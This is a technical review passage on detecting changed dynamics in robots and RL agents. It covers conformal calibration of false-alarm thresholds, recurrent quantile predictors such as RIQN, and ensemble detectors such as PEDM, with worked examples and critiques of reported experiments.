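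The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the dynamics model is inaccurate. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes the same threshold rule for distances to known transitions, scores from a generative model, and ensemble disagreement. But the guarantee doesn't limit missed changes, and a less accurate model can miss more of them. Suppose the noise in a robot's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and the score is the size of the residual. With an accurate model, the threshold for 5% false alarms is close to 0.098 m/s, and a shift of 0.15 m/s triggers an alarm on 85% of transitions. If the model's own errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, the threshold rises to about 0.31 m/s and the same shift triggers an alarm on only 16%. A random score with the same false-alarm rate would detect the shift on 5% of transitions.

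### From predicted quantiles to a calibrated interval

Some dynamics models predict quantiles of the next state instead of a mean and a variance. Suppose that on a smooth floor a model puts the 2.5% quantile of the next forward velocity at 0.90 m/s and the 97.5% quantile at 1.10 m/s. If both quantiles are right, 95% of nominal velocities fall between them, but fewer do if the model is overconfident.

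*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) corrects the interval with data. For predicted quantiles $q_{\text{lo}}$ and $q_{\text{hi}}$ and the observed value $s'$, the score is

$$e = \max\left(q_{\text{lo}} - s',\; s' - q_{\text{hi}}\right).$$

The score $e$ is the distance to the nearer end of the interval, positive outside and negative inside. A velocity of 1.15 scores 0.05, and a velocity of 1.00 scores −0.10. The designer calculates $e$ for each calibration case and finds the threshold by rank as before. If the threshold is 0.03, both ends move outwards by that amount, and the detector raises an alarm for any velocity outside 0.87 to 1.13. The threshold can also be negative, as *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) points out. A threshold of −0.02 would narrow the interval to 0.92–1.08.

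As with a standardised residual, the allowed error varies with the state. On gravel, the model might predict quantiles of 0.50 and 1.50, which the same correction widens to 0.47 and 1.53. With several state variables, the designer can rescale each one and use the largest $e$ as the score, so one threshold covers them all.

### Why single steps are the wrong unit

Successive steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable. A high score during a stumble makes a high score at the next step more likely, so 1,000 steps from one run may contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. A threshold set from those steps can be far off if the run was unusually smooth.

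A correct per-step false-alarm rate does not determine how many episodes contain a false alarm. At 1% per step, a nominal episode of 1,000 steps has ten expected false alarms. If the steps were independent, almost every nominal episode would contain at least one. If the alarms came in bursts of 50 at the same overall rate, only about 18% of episodes would.

Contreras and colleagues deal with the dependence by drawing one random step from each of 100 pedestrian trajectories. Their score is the largest variance, in any direction, among ten networks' predictions of the pedestrian's next position. They use the 97th smallest score as the threshold, which sets the per-step false-alarm rate at 4/101, or about 4%. In ten nominal test runs, the detector flagged 12 of 270 steps (4.4%). In ten runs where the pedestrian turned and ran towards the car, it flagged 210 of the 230 steps after the turn. The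 20 misses were all in the first two steps after the turn.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 270 steps came from only ten runs. The networks were also trained on the remaining steps of the calibration trajectories. Each prediction uses 14 consecutive positions, so a calibration case overlapped heavily with the training cases on either side. Its score may therefore have been lower than it would be for a new pedestrian.

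In a second test, Contreras and colleagues measured how often the detector flagged whole trajectories. They used Trajectron++, a larger published predictor, on recorded traffic and kept the per-step false-alarm setting of about 4%, but counted a trajectory as anomalous if any step exceeded the threshold. The detector flagged 869 of 6,230 nominal trajectories (13.9%) and 211 of the 230 trajectories with altered behaviour.

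### Calibrating on whole trajectories

The remedy is to treat each episode as a single case and use its highest score. The designer records 199 nominal episodes and sets the threshold at the 190th smallest of their maximum scores. A new episode contains an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so a nominal episode has at most a 5% chance of containing any alarm. Steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable.

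Calibrating single steps to the same standard would take far more data. A simple way to limit alarms to 5% of episodes is to divide the 5% evenly among an episode's 1,000 steps, which *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes as the naive approach. Each step then has a limit of 0.005%, and the rank rule requires at least 19,999 calibration cases, compared with 19 episodes when using episode maxima. Haider and colleagues held out only five episodes to set PEDM's maximum-score thresholds, and with five the rank rule cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in six nominal episodes.

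*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) smooths the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum, so a single noisy reading has less effect. It also averages the thresholds from 32 random splits of the nominal data, so that the result depends less on one choice of calibration runs. The rank argument covers a threshold from one set, so the guarantee for this average is probably only approximate. A running total that never decreases is simpler to calibrate, because its last value is also its highest. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this property to bound the chance of a false alarm at any point in a nominal run.

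One threshold for the whole episode can be insensitive. If scores are always high while a robot arm makes contact with an object, those few steps determine the maximum, and a moderately high score during an easy movement passes unnoticed. *Foresight* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that varies over time. At each timestep $t$, it calculates the average nominal score $\mu_t$ and a typical deviation $\sigma_t$. The score for run $i$ is its largest standardised deviation,

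$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s^{(i)}_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

and the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these values, $\hat q$, gives the threshold $\mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$. With $\hat q = 3$, the threshold would be 5 during a contact phase with mean 2 and deviation 1, and 0.8 during an easy phase with mean 0.5 and deviation 0.1.

Foresight's formulas compute the average and the deviations from it on the same runs, which affects the guarantee. Each calibration run pulls the average slightly towards itself, but a new run does not, so new runs tend to deviate a little more. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) avoids this by computing the average and the deviations on separate sets of runs. *ReAP* (2026) also separates them, but it uses a plain empirical quantile, claims no finite-sample guarantee, and checks its false alarms on held-out runs.

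*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measured the drawbacks of strict thresholds. It predicted failures of robot policies rather than detecting changed dynamics, and raised an alarm only when two scores exceeded their thresholds at the same time.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, with conformal calibration | 59% | 13% |
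| Band around the average nominal profile, with conformal calibration | 72% | 16% |
| More sensitive time-varying threshold | 91% | 35% |

The sensitive threshold also gave earlier warnings. The best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed failure, which conformal calibration can't determine.

### Allowing a few high scores per trajectory

A less strict option is to ignore a small share of each trajectory's highest scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does this for a safety filter, which replaces a robot's intended action with a fallback when it predicts trouble. The predictions come from a latent world model, which compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. In unfamiliar situations, such a model can predict impossible futures.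 In one example, a car is about to enter a danger zone that was absent from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

The filter therefore also checks whether the networks in an ensemble agree on the next internal state. It measures disagreement as the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Noise that every network predicts contributes to both terms and mostly cancels out.

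To calibrate the threshold, Seo and colleagues summarise each nominal trajectory by the 95th percentile of its disagreement values, then apply the rank rule to these summaries. With 500 trajectories and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 476th smallest summary. This guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, a new nominal trajectory has at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold. A trajectory of 1,000 steps could therefore exceed the threshold 50 times and still meet this condition. Using each trajectory's maximum instead would rule this out, but Seo and colleagues found that noise in the disagreement values then pushed the threshold so high that many unfamiliar transitions were classified as familiar.

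The threshold was tested on a simulated car that had to stay out of a region absent from its training data. The car's true dynamics were known, so the safe states could be calculated. The test also included thresholds 0.3 above and 0.3 below the calibrated value.

| Threshold | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3.3% | 14.8% |
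| Calibrated | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56.1% | 1.3% |

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20% with the calibrated filter. The calibrated filter left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% in each of the other two conditions.

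These results concern unfamiliar situations, not altered physics. Calibration can't make a disagreement score detect a shift in dynamics at a familiar state and action. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation, and they stress that the guarantee covers only the disagreement check, not the robot's safety. The robot should halt and ask for help if even the fallback action's score exceeds the threshold.

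### A detector with a claimed detection guarantee

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to transitions themselves and claim more than a limit on false alarms. They call a transition from $s_1$ to $s_2$ out-of-distribution if

$$P\left(E_{\text{train}}[s \mid s_1] \neq s_2\right) > \delta,$$

where $E_{\text{train}}[s \mid s_1]$ is the next state that the training environment produces on average under the policy, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. For continuous states, this can't be the working test, because the next state almost never equals the average exactly. For discrete states, they suggest replacing the average with the most frequent next state. The definition deliberately includes very noisy transitions, so a step on gravel could count as out-of-distribution even if the robot had trained on gravel.

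Their detector is an ensemble of five conditional variational autoencoders. In each, an encoder compresses $s_2$ into a short random code, given $s_1$, and a decoder reconstructs $s_2$ from the code and $s_1$. Training on nominal transitions should make the reconstruction accurate for common transitions and poor for rare ones. The score is the mean squared reconstruction error. Unlike an ordinary dynamics model, each autoencoder receives the observed next state as input, so it might reconstruct an abnormal next state well by passing it through the code. The action is not an input, because the fixed policy determines it.

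To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the policy for $M$ steps in the training environment, pool the $5M$ errors and sort them. The threshold is the error whose rank is $5M\delta$ rounded down. In deployment, the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold.

They describe this as guaranteeing a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, but the threshold comes from nominal errors only. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 95% of nominal errors lie above it. Errors in a changed environment would exceed it at least as often if they were generally no smaller than nominal ones, but calibration does not establish this. That assumption fails for a shift that leaves the next state unchanged or happens to make it easier to reconstruct. Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the claim further. If the networks were independent, all five errors would exceed the threshold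 in only 77% of nominal transitions, and each of those would be a false alarm.

With $\delta = 0.95$, only 5% of nominal errors lie above the threshold, so all five exceed it together at most 5% of the time. This limit on false alarms is useful, but it still requires exchangeable steps, and the calibration steps may not be exchangeable because they come from continuous runs.

They tested the detector on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), walking on four legs (Ant), swinging up a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). Each task had 1,000 unaltered episodes, another 500 episodes with random changes to physical parameters such as gravity, wind, mass, length and motor torque, and another 500 with random disturbances to the actions. The baselines were PEDM, DEXTER, which uses time-series features, and two methods that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching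 off parts of a network, MC-DC and UBOOD. The table gives the AUROC.

| Task | Changed parameters: autoencoders | Changed parameters: best baseline | Disturbed actions: autoencoders | Disturbed actions: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 (PEDM) | 0.809 | 0.733 (DEXTER) |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 (PEDM) | 0.768 | 0.829 (DEXTER) |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 (PEDM) | 0.770 | 0.814 (DEXTER) |
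| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.750 (MC-DC) | 0.757 | 0.779 (DEXTER) |

The autoencoders are clearly ahead only in LunarLander. Prashant and colleagues emphasise the average over the two kinds of change, where the autoencoders beat PEDM and DEXTER in all four tasks. However, DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of the tasks. The results have no error bars, so differences of about 0.01 mean little. The random parameter values could also fall close to the originals. For example, Ant's torque was scaled by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and some of those changes may have been too small for any detector.

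They also compared rarely visited, unpredictable states with familiar ones in the unaltered environment. The autoencoders' AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.936, while UBOOD's ranged from 0.755 to 0.877 and outperformed them on the pendulum. This supports their claim that the detector responds to unfamiliar states. However, if a detector responds to both unfamiliar states and changes in the environment, the operator can't tell from an alarm which one occurred.

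AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so none of these results test the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues do not report how often the calibrated detector raised alarms in nominal episodes or failed to detect altered ones.

### Rare states

The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate averaged over states, so a detector can meet a 5% limit while raising false alarms on 81% of steps in the rarest twentieth of states and 1% of steps in the rest.

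The designer can define regions in advance and calibrate a separate threshold for each, which guarantees a false-alarm rate in every region but requires more data. If the 199 calibration cases are single steps from different episodes, only about ten of them come from the rarest twentieth of states. Ten cases can't support a false-alarm limit below 1/11, or about 9%. A 5% limit requires 19 cases from those states, which takes about 380 episodes on average. A separate threshold also makes the detector less sensitive in rare states, because nominal scores are higher there.

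### New policies and new conditions

Exchangeability also requires the new episodes to come from the same process as the calibration episodes. A retrained policy or a different starting position violates this requirement even if the physics is the same. Suppose a new policy spends 25% of its time in the rare states that made up only 5% of the calibration data. If the false-alarm rate stays at 81% in those states and 1% elsewhere, the overall rate rises from 5% to 21%.

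The guarantee also no longer applies when the task is new. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tests its detector on tasks that are not available at calibration. Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators use the robot as further causes. Calibrating in a simulator is also risky. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle in Presence of Actuator Degradations and Failures* (2024) calibrates intervals in simulation but warns that the guarantee is useful only if the data represent the real vehicle's dynamics, which requires real-world data.

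If the designer can bound the difference between the old and new conditions, a stricter threshold can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies this principle by widening its prediction intervals. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. If it is at most 0.03, calibrating for a 2% false-alarm rate keeps the actual rate at or below 5%. In the example of the new policy, the share of time in rare states changed by 20 percentage points, so this method could not guarantee 5% at any threshold. A stricter threshold also makes real shifts harder to detect.

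### Thresholds that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction updates the threshold during operation instead of assuming exchangeable data. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses it because successive states of a moving system are rarely exchangeable. The paper's purpose is to plan safe actions, so the prediction intervals should widen when predictions get worse.

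An alarm threshold that adjusts itself to maintain a fixed alarm rate can hide the shift it is meant to detect. Suppose the threshold rises by 0.0475 after every alarm and falls by 0.0025 after every step without one, so that it settles where 5% of steps trigger alarms. If the nominal scores follow a standard normal distribution, that threshold is about 1.64. A shift then raises every score by 3. At first, 91% of steps trigger an alarm, but each alarm raises the threshold, and after about 130 steps (6.5 seconds at 20 steps per second) the alarm rate has fallen to roughly 16%. It eventually returns to 5%, although the dynamics are still different.

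A designer who needs adaptive intervals for control can keep a second, frozen threshold for the alarm. A steady rise in the adaptive threshold from 1.64 to about 4.64 is also a sign that the environment or the robot has changed.

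## Tests of recurrent quantile predictors

A photograph of a sliding block shows where the block is but not how fast it is moving. A second photograph shortly afterwards gives the speed, and a third gives the acceleration. A dynamics model that receives only the latest observation has to predict a wide range of next positions, and the effects of a real shift can fall within that range and go unnoticed. A history of observations lets the model narrow the range. The history also contains clues about properties that no sensor measures, such as the weight of a load, which helps prediction but can harm detection.

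Danesh and Fern started this line of work in 2021 with the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). They made the network recurrent because one observation may not capture everything that determines the next, for example when the policy itself has memory.

### How RIQN predicts and scores

RIQN's memory is a gated recurrent unit, a layer that holds 64 numbers and updates them at every step using their previous values and the new observation. Each observed variable has its own network. The simulated four-legged robot Ant has 28 observed variables, so an ensemble of five models contains 140 networks.

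Each network takes an extra input $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and outputs its estimate $q$ of the $\tau$ quantile, the value that the next reading should stay below with probability $\tau$. Training minimises a quantile loss. For an observed value $s'$ and the difference $u = s' - q$, its basic form is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

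If the network predicts that the 90% quantile of a robot's next velocity is 1.05 m/s, an observation of 1.15 m/s gives a loss of $0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.09$, while an observation of 0.95 m/s gives a loss of $0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.01$. The loss is nine times as large when the estimate is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so training raises the estimate until only one observation in ten lies above it.

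Danesh and Fern use a smoothed version, the asymmetric Huber loss. In its usual form, it replaces the absolute difference $|u|$ with $u^2/(2\kappa)$ for differences up to a chosen size $\kappa$ and with $|u| - \kappa/2$ for larger ones. A small $\kappa$ changes little, but if $\kappa$ is larger than nearly all the differences, the loss becomes an asymmetric squared error, and its minimum is no longer a quantile. With such a large $\kappa$, for a velocity with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.05, training would give 1.043 instead of the true 90% quantile of 1.064, and the predicted distribution would be too narrow.

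To draw a sample, the detector picks $\tau$ at random and takes the network's output. The distribution can have any shape, so a foot that either grips or slides can produce two separate clusters of samples. To predict $\Delta$ steps ahead, the detector adds each sampled observation to the history before sampling the next one. Errors can compound because the network receives its own output as input. RIQN's training therefore uses scheduled sampling, which mixes recorded observations with the network's samples as inputs.

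The score at step $t$ is the average distance between the observation $o_t$ and the samples predicted for that step from the history up to $t-\Delta$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{Me}\sum_{i=1}^{Me} \left\lVert o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)} \right\rVert_1 ,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences over all variables. In the main tests, each of the $e = 5$ models supplies $M = 8$ samples.

RIQN takes past observations as input but not actions, so it learns the combined behavior of the environment and the policy. If the policy computes each action directly from the observation, the network can in principle learn that relationship, and leaving out the actions loses little information. But a new policy could cause an alarm even if the environment hasn't changed. RIQN could also miss a real change, such as a heavier load, if the controller compensates for it and keeps the observations normal, as in the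 example of the block held at constant speed.

The average distance has another weakness, which the expected scores for one velocity illustrate.

| Predicted velocity (m/s) | Observed velocity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor: mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Smooth floor: mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Gravel: mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
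| Foot grips (1.00) or slides (0.50), equally likely | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Foot grips (1.00) or slides (0.50), equally likely | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An ordinary step on gravel scores higher than a residual of three standard deviations on the smooth floor. In the last two rows, a normal outcome gets the same score as one that never occurs under the nominal dynamics. Chobanov (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objects that when several next states are possible, only some of the samples can match the one that occurs, and the rest raise the score. He also notes that RIQN's tests used deterministic environments, where the problem should be mild.

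### The 2021 experiment

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN in seven simulated environments. Three are classic control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The other four are the walking or running robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. In each environment, they trained the predictors on 10,000 nominal trajectories from a trained policy and tested them on 1,000 trajectories for each of eight anomaly types. In every test trajectory, a disturbance began at a random time and lasted until the end.

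Four anomaly types were sensor faults, such as slow drift, and four were dynamics anomalies: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and altered components. For the walking robots, "wind" was a value added to the action, so it resembled an actuator fault. Gravity for these robots ranged from 9.8 to at most 10.5 m/s², an increase of up to about 7%, so some runs labelled anomalous may have been almost normal.

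They chose disturbances that reduced the reward without making the robot fall at once, because a fall is easy to detect. The table gives the results for predictions one step ahead, with the dynamics anomalies in the last two columns.

| Environment | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, dynamics anomalies | False-alarm rate | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.000 | 0.834 | 9% | 4.2 |
| CartPole | 0.979 | 0.839 | 16% | 3.6 |
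| LunarLander | 1.000 | 0.819 | 8% | 6.7 |
| Ant | 1.000 | 0.783 | 7% | 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.829 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Hopper | 0.993 | 0.836 | 12% | 5.2 |
| Walker2D | 0.740 (probably misprinted) | 0.867 | 11% | 4.4 |

Dynamics anomalies were harder to detect than sensor faults but usually more harmful. In every environment except HalfCheetah, even the mildest dynamics anomaly reduced the reward more than the worst sensor fault did. Altered engine power in LunarLander, for example, cut the average reward from 213.5 to 81.0.

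The short delays are partly due to the high false-alarm rates. In CartPole, a detector that raised alarms at random on 16% of steps would take about six steps on average to raise one, compared with 3.6 for RIQN. RIQN's advantage is much clearer in Ant, where a random detector with a 7% alarm rate would take about 14 steps and RIQN took 2.6. Danesh and Fern consider the false-alarm rates far too high for practical use and call for an improvement of orders of magnitude.

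The AUROC compares scores from before and after the disturbance within the same run. Mittag and colleagues object to this design because a learned model's error also changes over an undisturbed episode, so a good AUROC may be partly due to that change.

The Walker2D row is almost certainly wrong. It is the only row in which sensor faults appear harder to detect than dynamics anomalies, although according to the paper's text they are easier to detect in every environment and for every model. The row's sensor-fault values are 0.740 for RIQN, 0.968 for a variant of RIQN, 1.000 for a recurrent network without probabilities, and 0.996 for a random forest. In the other six environments, the random forest is the worst of the four, with values from 0.78 to 0.84. Reversing the order of the Walker2D values would make the random forest the worst there too and give RIQN 0.996.

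Other numbers in the paper don't confirm this correction. A separate table gives RIQN's average over all eight anomaly types, which is 0.851 for Walker2D. Averaging the two AUROC columns gives 0.804 with the printed value and 0.932 with the reversed one. In the other environments, the two-column average is 2.7 to 4.9 percentage points higher than the separate table's figure. The perfect sensor scores are also suspicious. An average of 1.000 requires near-perfect detection of all four sensor faults, but the paper reports that slow drift scored significantly worse than the others at one step ahead. The sensor column is therefore probably too high, which makes the size of the gap between sensor faults and dynamics anomalies less credible than its existence.

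### Memory, ensemble size and horizon

To test whether the recurrent memory helped, Danesh and Fern replaced the recurrent layer with a fixed window of recent observations. The AUROC at one step ahead fell from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 in Ant. Recurrence therefore did better than a fixed window, though the test covered only these two environments. It doesn't show whether history improves on a single observation, because both versions used past observations.

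Comparing the other models gives weaker evidence that recurrence helps. On dynamics anomalies, the non-probabilistic recurrent network averaged 0.78 over the seven environments, while the random forest, which uses a fixed window, averaged 0.77 and scored higher in five of them. RIQN averaged 0.83 and beat the non-probabilistic network in all seven, so predicting a distribution probably helped.

It is unclear why memory should help in these environments, because the observations are the simulator's state features and probably leave little hidden. Perhaps disturbed observations corrupt the memory, which keeps later predictions poor and later scores high. As Chobanov points out, RIQN has not been tested in environments that hide important parts of the state, where memory should matter most.

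The results have no error bars, but comparing RIQN with its mean sampling variant gives a rough idea of the random variation. The variant averages the samples at each intermediate step of a longer forecast and feeds the average back in. A one-step forecast has no intermediate steps, so the two versions should perform the same, but their one-step AUROCs for dynamics anomalies differ by up to 6.7 percentage points. A difference of a few points in a single environment is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

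Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC by 2.8 to 7.5 points when predicting one step ahead. Increasing the number of samples per model from 8 to 32 or 128 brought no improvement, so the gain did not come merely from having more samples. Using only four samples per model gave worse results.

A small shift adds up when the model predicts further ahead. For the sliding block with 10% more mass, each step lowers the velocity by 0.45 standard deviations of the noise. Over $\Delta$ steps, the effect grows in proportion to $\Delta$ and the noise only to $\sqrt{\Delta}$. With a perfect model, a forecast 20 steps ahead would be off by about two standard deviations once all 20 steps lie after the change, and the AUROC of a single squared residual would rise from 0.53 to 0.86. A longer horizon does not help against a constant model error, because that error also grows in proportion to $\Delta$.

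This may be why RIQN's average AUROC was similar at horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps in simulators with almost no noise. Longer horizons improved detection of slow sensor drift but worsened detection of dead sensors and, slightly, of dynamics anomalies.

Danesh and Fern state that a horizon of $\Delta$ delays detection by at least $\Delta$ steps, and the delays they measured grew by about that much. Their formula doesn't require this delay, because the forecast for step $t$ already exists when the observation for that step arrives. The first abnormal observation can therefore raise the score immediately.

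### Recurrent predictors in 2025 and 2026

Several later detectors do not use recurrent prediction. None of the eight detectors in Mittag and colleagues' OOD-RL-Bench is a recurrent or transformer predictor. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data, and reports average accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong baselines with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. One attempt to reproduce RIQN's results failed.

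Domberg and Schildbach use a recurrent predictor, the world model of a learning algorithm called DreamerV3. At every step, it predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. The score is the mean absolute error over those 15 steps and all state variables, not divided by a predicted spread. The method raises an alarm if either the observation error or the reward error is unusually high.

One simulation halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint in a two-legged walker. Another cut the speed of three actuators in one hind leg of a four-legged robot to a third. The agent detected the change and began retraining in both simulations, but partly because of the reward. With the four-legged robot, a clear drop in reward revealed the change. Some damaged walkers were almost unaffected. The results include neither AUROC nor false-alarm rates.

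An earlier experiment shows why a single threshold may not be enough. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, a simulated arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. The smoothed observation error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pick-up and fell to about 0.4 while the arm held the ball. Tripling the elbow's gear ratio then raised the error to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this fault would also raise an alarm during every similar pick-up. A threshold that varies over the task could avoid this.

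### When the predictor adapts to the new physics

RIQN was trained on one set of physical parameters per environment, so nothing in training pushed its memory to infer a changed mass. A predictor trained on many masses can learn to infer the current mass from recent steps, because doing so improves its predictions. After a sudden change in mass, its residuals rise, then look normal again as it infers the new mass, even though the physics still differs from nominal.

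Latent-variable dynamics models, like the one by Perez and colleagues, do this explicitly. Bayes' rule updates the estimate of their extra input $z$, which represents hidden properties such as mass or friction, after each transition:

$$p(z \mid \text{data up to } t+1) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z)\; p(z \mid \text{data up to } t).$$

If a block is heavier than before, each transition makes a larger mass more plausible, which lowers the predicted velocity. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (Shaj, Büchler and colleagues, 2022) adds variables for hidden properties such as mass to a recurrent model. *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) infers the hidden properties from a small amount of recent data and tests the method on a real sliding task.

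Models without an explicit $z$ can also adapt. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a transformer learned to predict an unfamiliar linear system from the observations in its input. On steps 2 to 7, its error closely matched that of a standard formula for fitting such a system.

An adaptive predictor can hide much of the evidence that the block's mass has risen by 10%. Suppose a simple one corrects each prediction by the average residual of the last 20 steps, or one second. Half of the shift is still visible ten steps after the change and none after 20, so waiting longer doesn't help. The expected evidence totals only about 0.7, while a likelihood ratio of 1,000 requires 6.9. If the mass doubles, the evidence exceeds 6.9 within three steps, so the alarm can still go off in time. A gradual change is the hardest to detect. If the mass rises by 10% over 1,000 steps,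 the visible error stays at about 1% of the full shift.

*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of recovery in simulation. Its predictor combines a fast correction, which decays within a few steps, with a slow one that persists. In two examples, a robot arm picked up a load while its joint friction changed. The one-step error jumped to 4.3 times its previous value in one arm and 31.8 times in the other, then fell. Over 1,586 lasting changes, the average error of forecasts up to 40 steps ahead fell by 59% within four steps, or 0.2 seconds. For the strongest competing models, which also adapt, it fell by 49%. Recovery this fast is good for planning. The paper did not test detection, but an alarm that needs several seconds of high residuals could miss the change.

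*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows the complete pattern outside robotics, in a detection test that applied a pretrained forecaster to recordings from a water-treatment plant. The prediction error spiked when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found, was also close to zero. The forecaster was not a robot model and had no actions as input, but the cause is the same. Once its input window contained only abnormal data, it predicted that data well.

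The alarm rules in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of gradual drift, all compare the current prediction error with a baseline from before the drift. This fixed baseline keeps the threshold from adapting, but the error can still shrink if the predictor adapts, so the alarm may miss the drift.

One way to keep the predictor from adapting to changed physics is to train it on nominal physics only, as for RIQN. In the earlier DreamerV3 study, the walker's prediction errors recurred with each fall after gravity increased by 50%, which suggests that a recurrent predictor trained in one environment does not necessarily adapt. However, a predictor trained only on nominal physics can raise alarms for harmless variation, such as a slightly heavier load. Another option is to train on varied physics but hold $z$ at its nominal value during monitoring, as in the crane system.

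A detector can also monitor the inferred variables. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the predictor's slow internal state moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it. It moved no further than usual after a brief push or impact. This difference would help a detector distinguish a new load from a collision. However, a factor of 1.4 is small, and one cannot estimate how many false alarms the detector would raise without knowing how much the state's movement normally varies.

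## Tests of model ensembles in simulated robots

PEDM, the ensemble detector of Haider and colleagues, predicts each next state from only the current state and action. Because it has no memory of earlier steps, it can't adapt to changed physics during a run the way a recurrent predictor might. Designers of later detectors often use PEDM as a baseline, so the 2023 experiments that tested it are worth examining closely.

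### The 2023 experiment

The experiments used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), moving a robot arm's hand to a target (Reacher) and pushing an object to a target with an arm (Pusher). For each task, Haider and colleagues trained a policy until it stopped improving and recorded 50 nominal episodes. They fitted PEDM's five networks to 45 of these. To compute the score, they drew 200 samples from each network and took the smallest error.

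They disturbed the robots in five ways, one at a time:

- multiplying the mass of every body part by a constant
- multiplying the policy's action by a constant
- adding a constant to the action
- adding random noise to the action
- pushing one body part with a constant external force

The three changes to the action resemble faulty motors, and none of the disturbances is a sensor fault. Each disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode, with 100 test episodes per disturbance.

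"Severe" disturbances changed the original values by up to 100%. Haider and colleagues picked the disturbance strengths by hand for each task, so that the policy performed visibly worse but did not fail completely. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five disturbances.

| Severe disturbances | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
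| Distance to the nearest recorded transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network with actions as input | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian density of the states | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Printed change in reward | −2% | −15% | −9% | 12% |

The 12% for Reacher is probably a loss too, because rewards in that task are negative.

PEDM ranks first or ties for first everywhere. Its lead is largest in CartPole, where the policy corrected even strong disturbances and kept the pole in familiar positions. As with the block held at constant speed, the states look normal, and a model needs the action as input to detect that they should have been different. Haider and colleagues ran two of the other detectors with and without the action, and the results support this explanation. In CartPole, including the action raised the nearest-transition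 detector's score from 0.49 to 0.65 and the recurrent network's from 0.55 to 0.64. Both are still far below PEDM's 0.96, so using the action accounts for only part of its lead.

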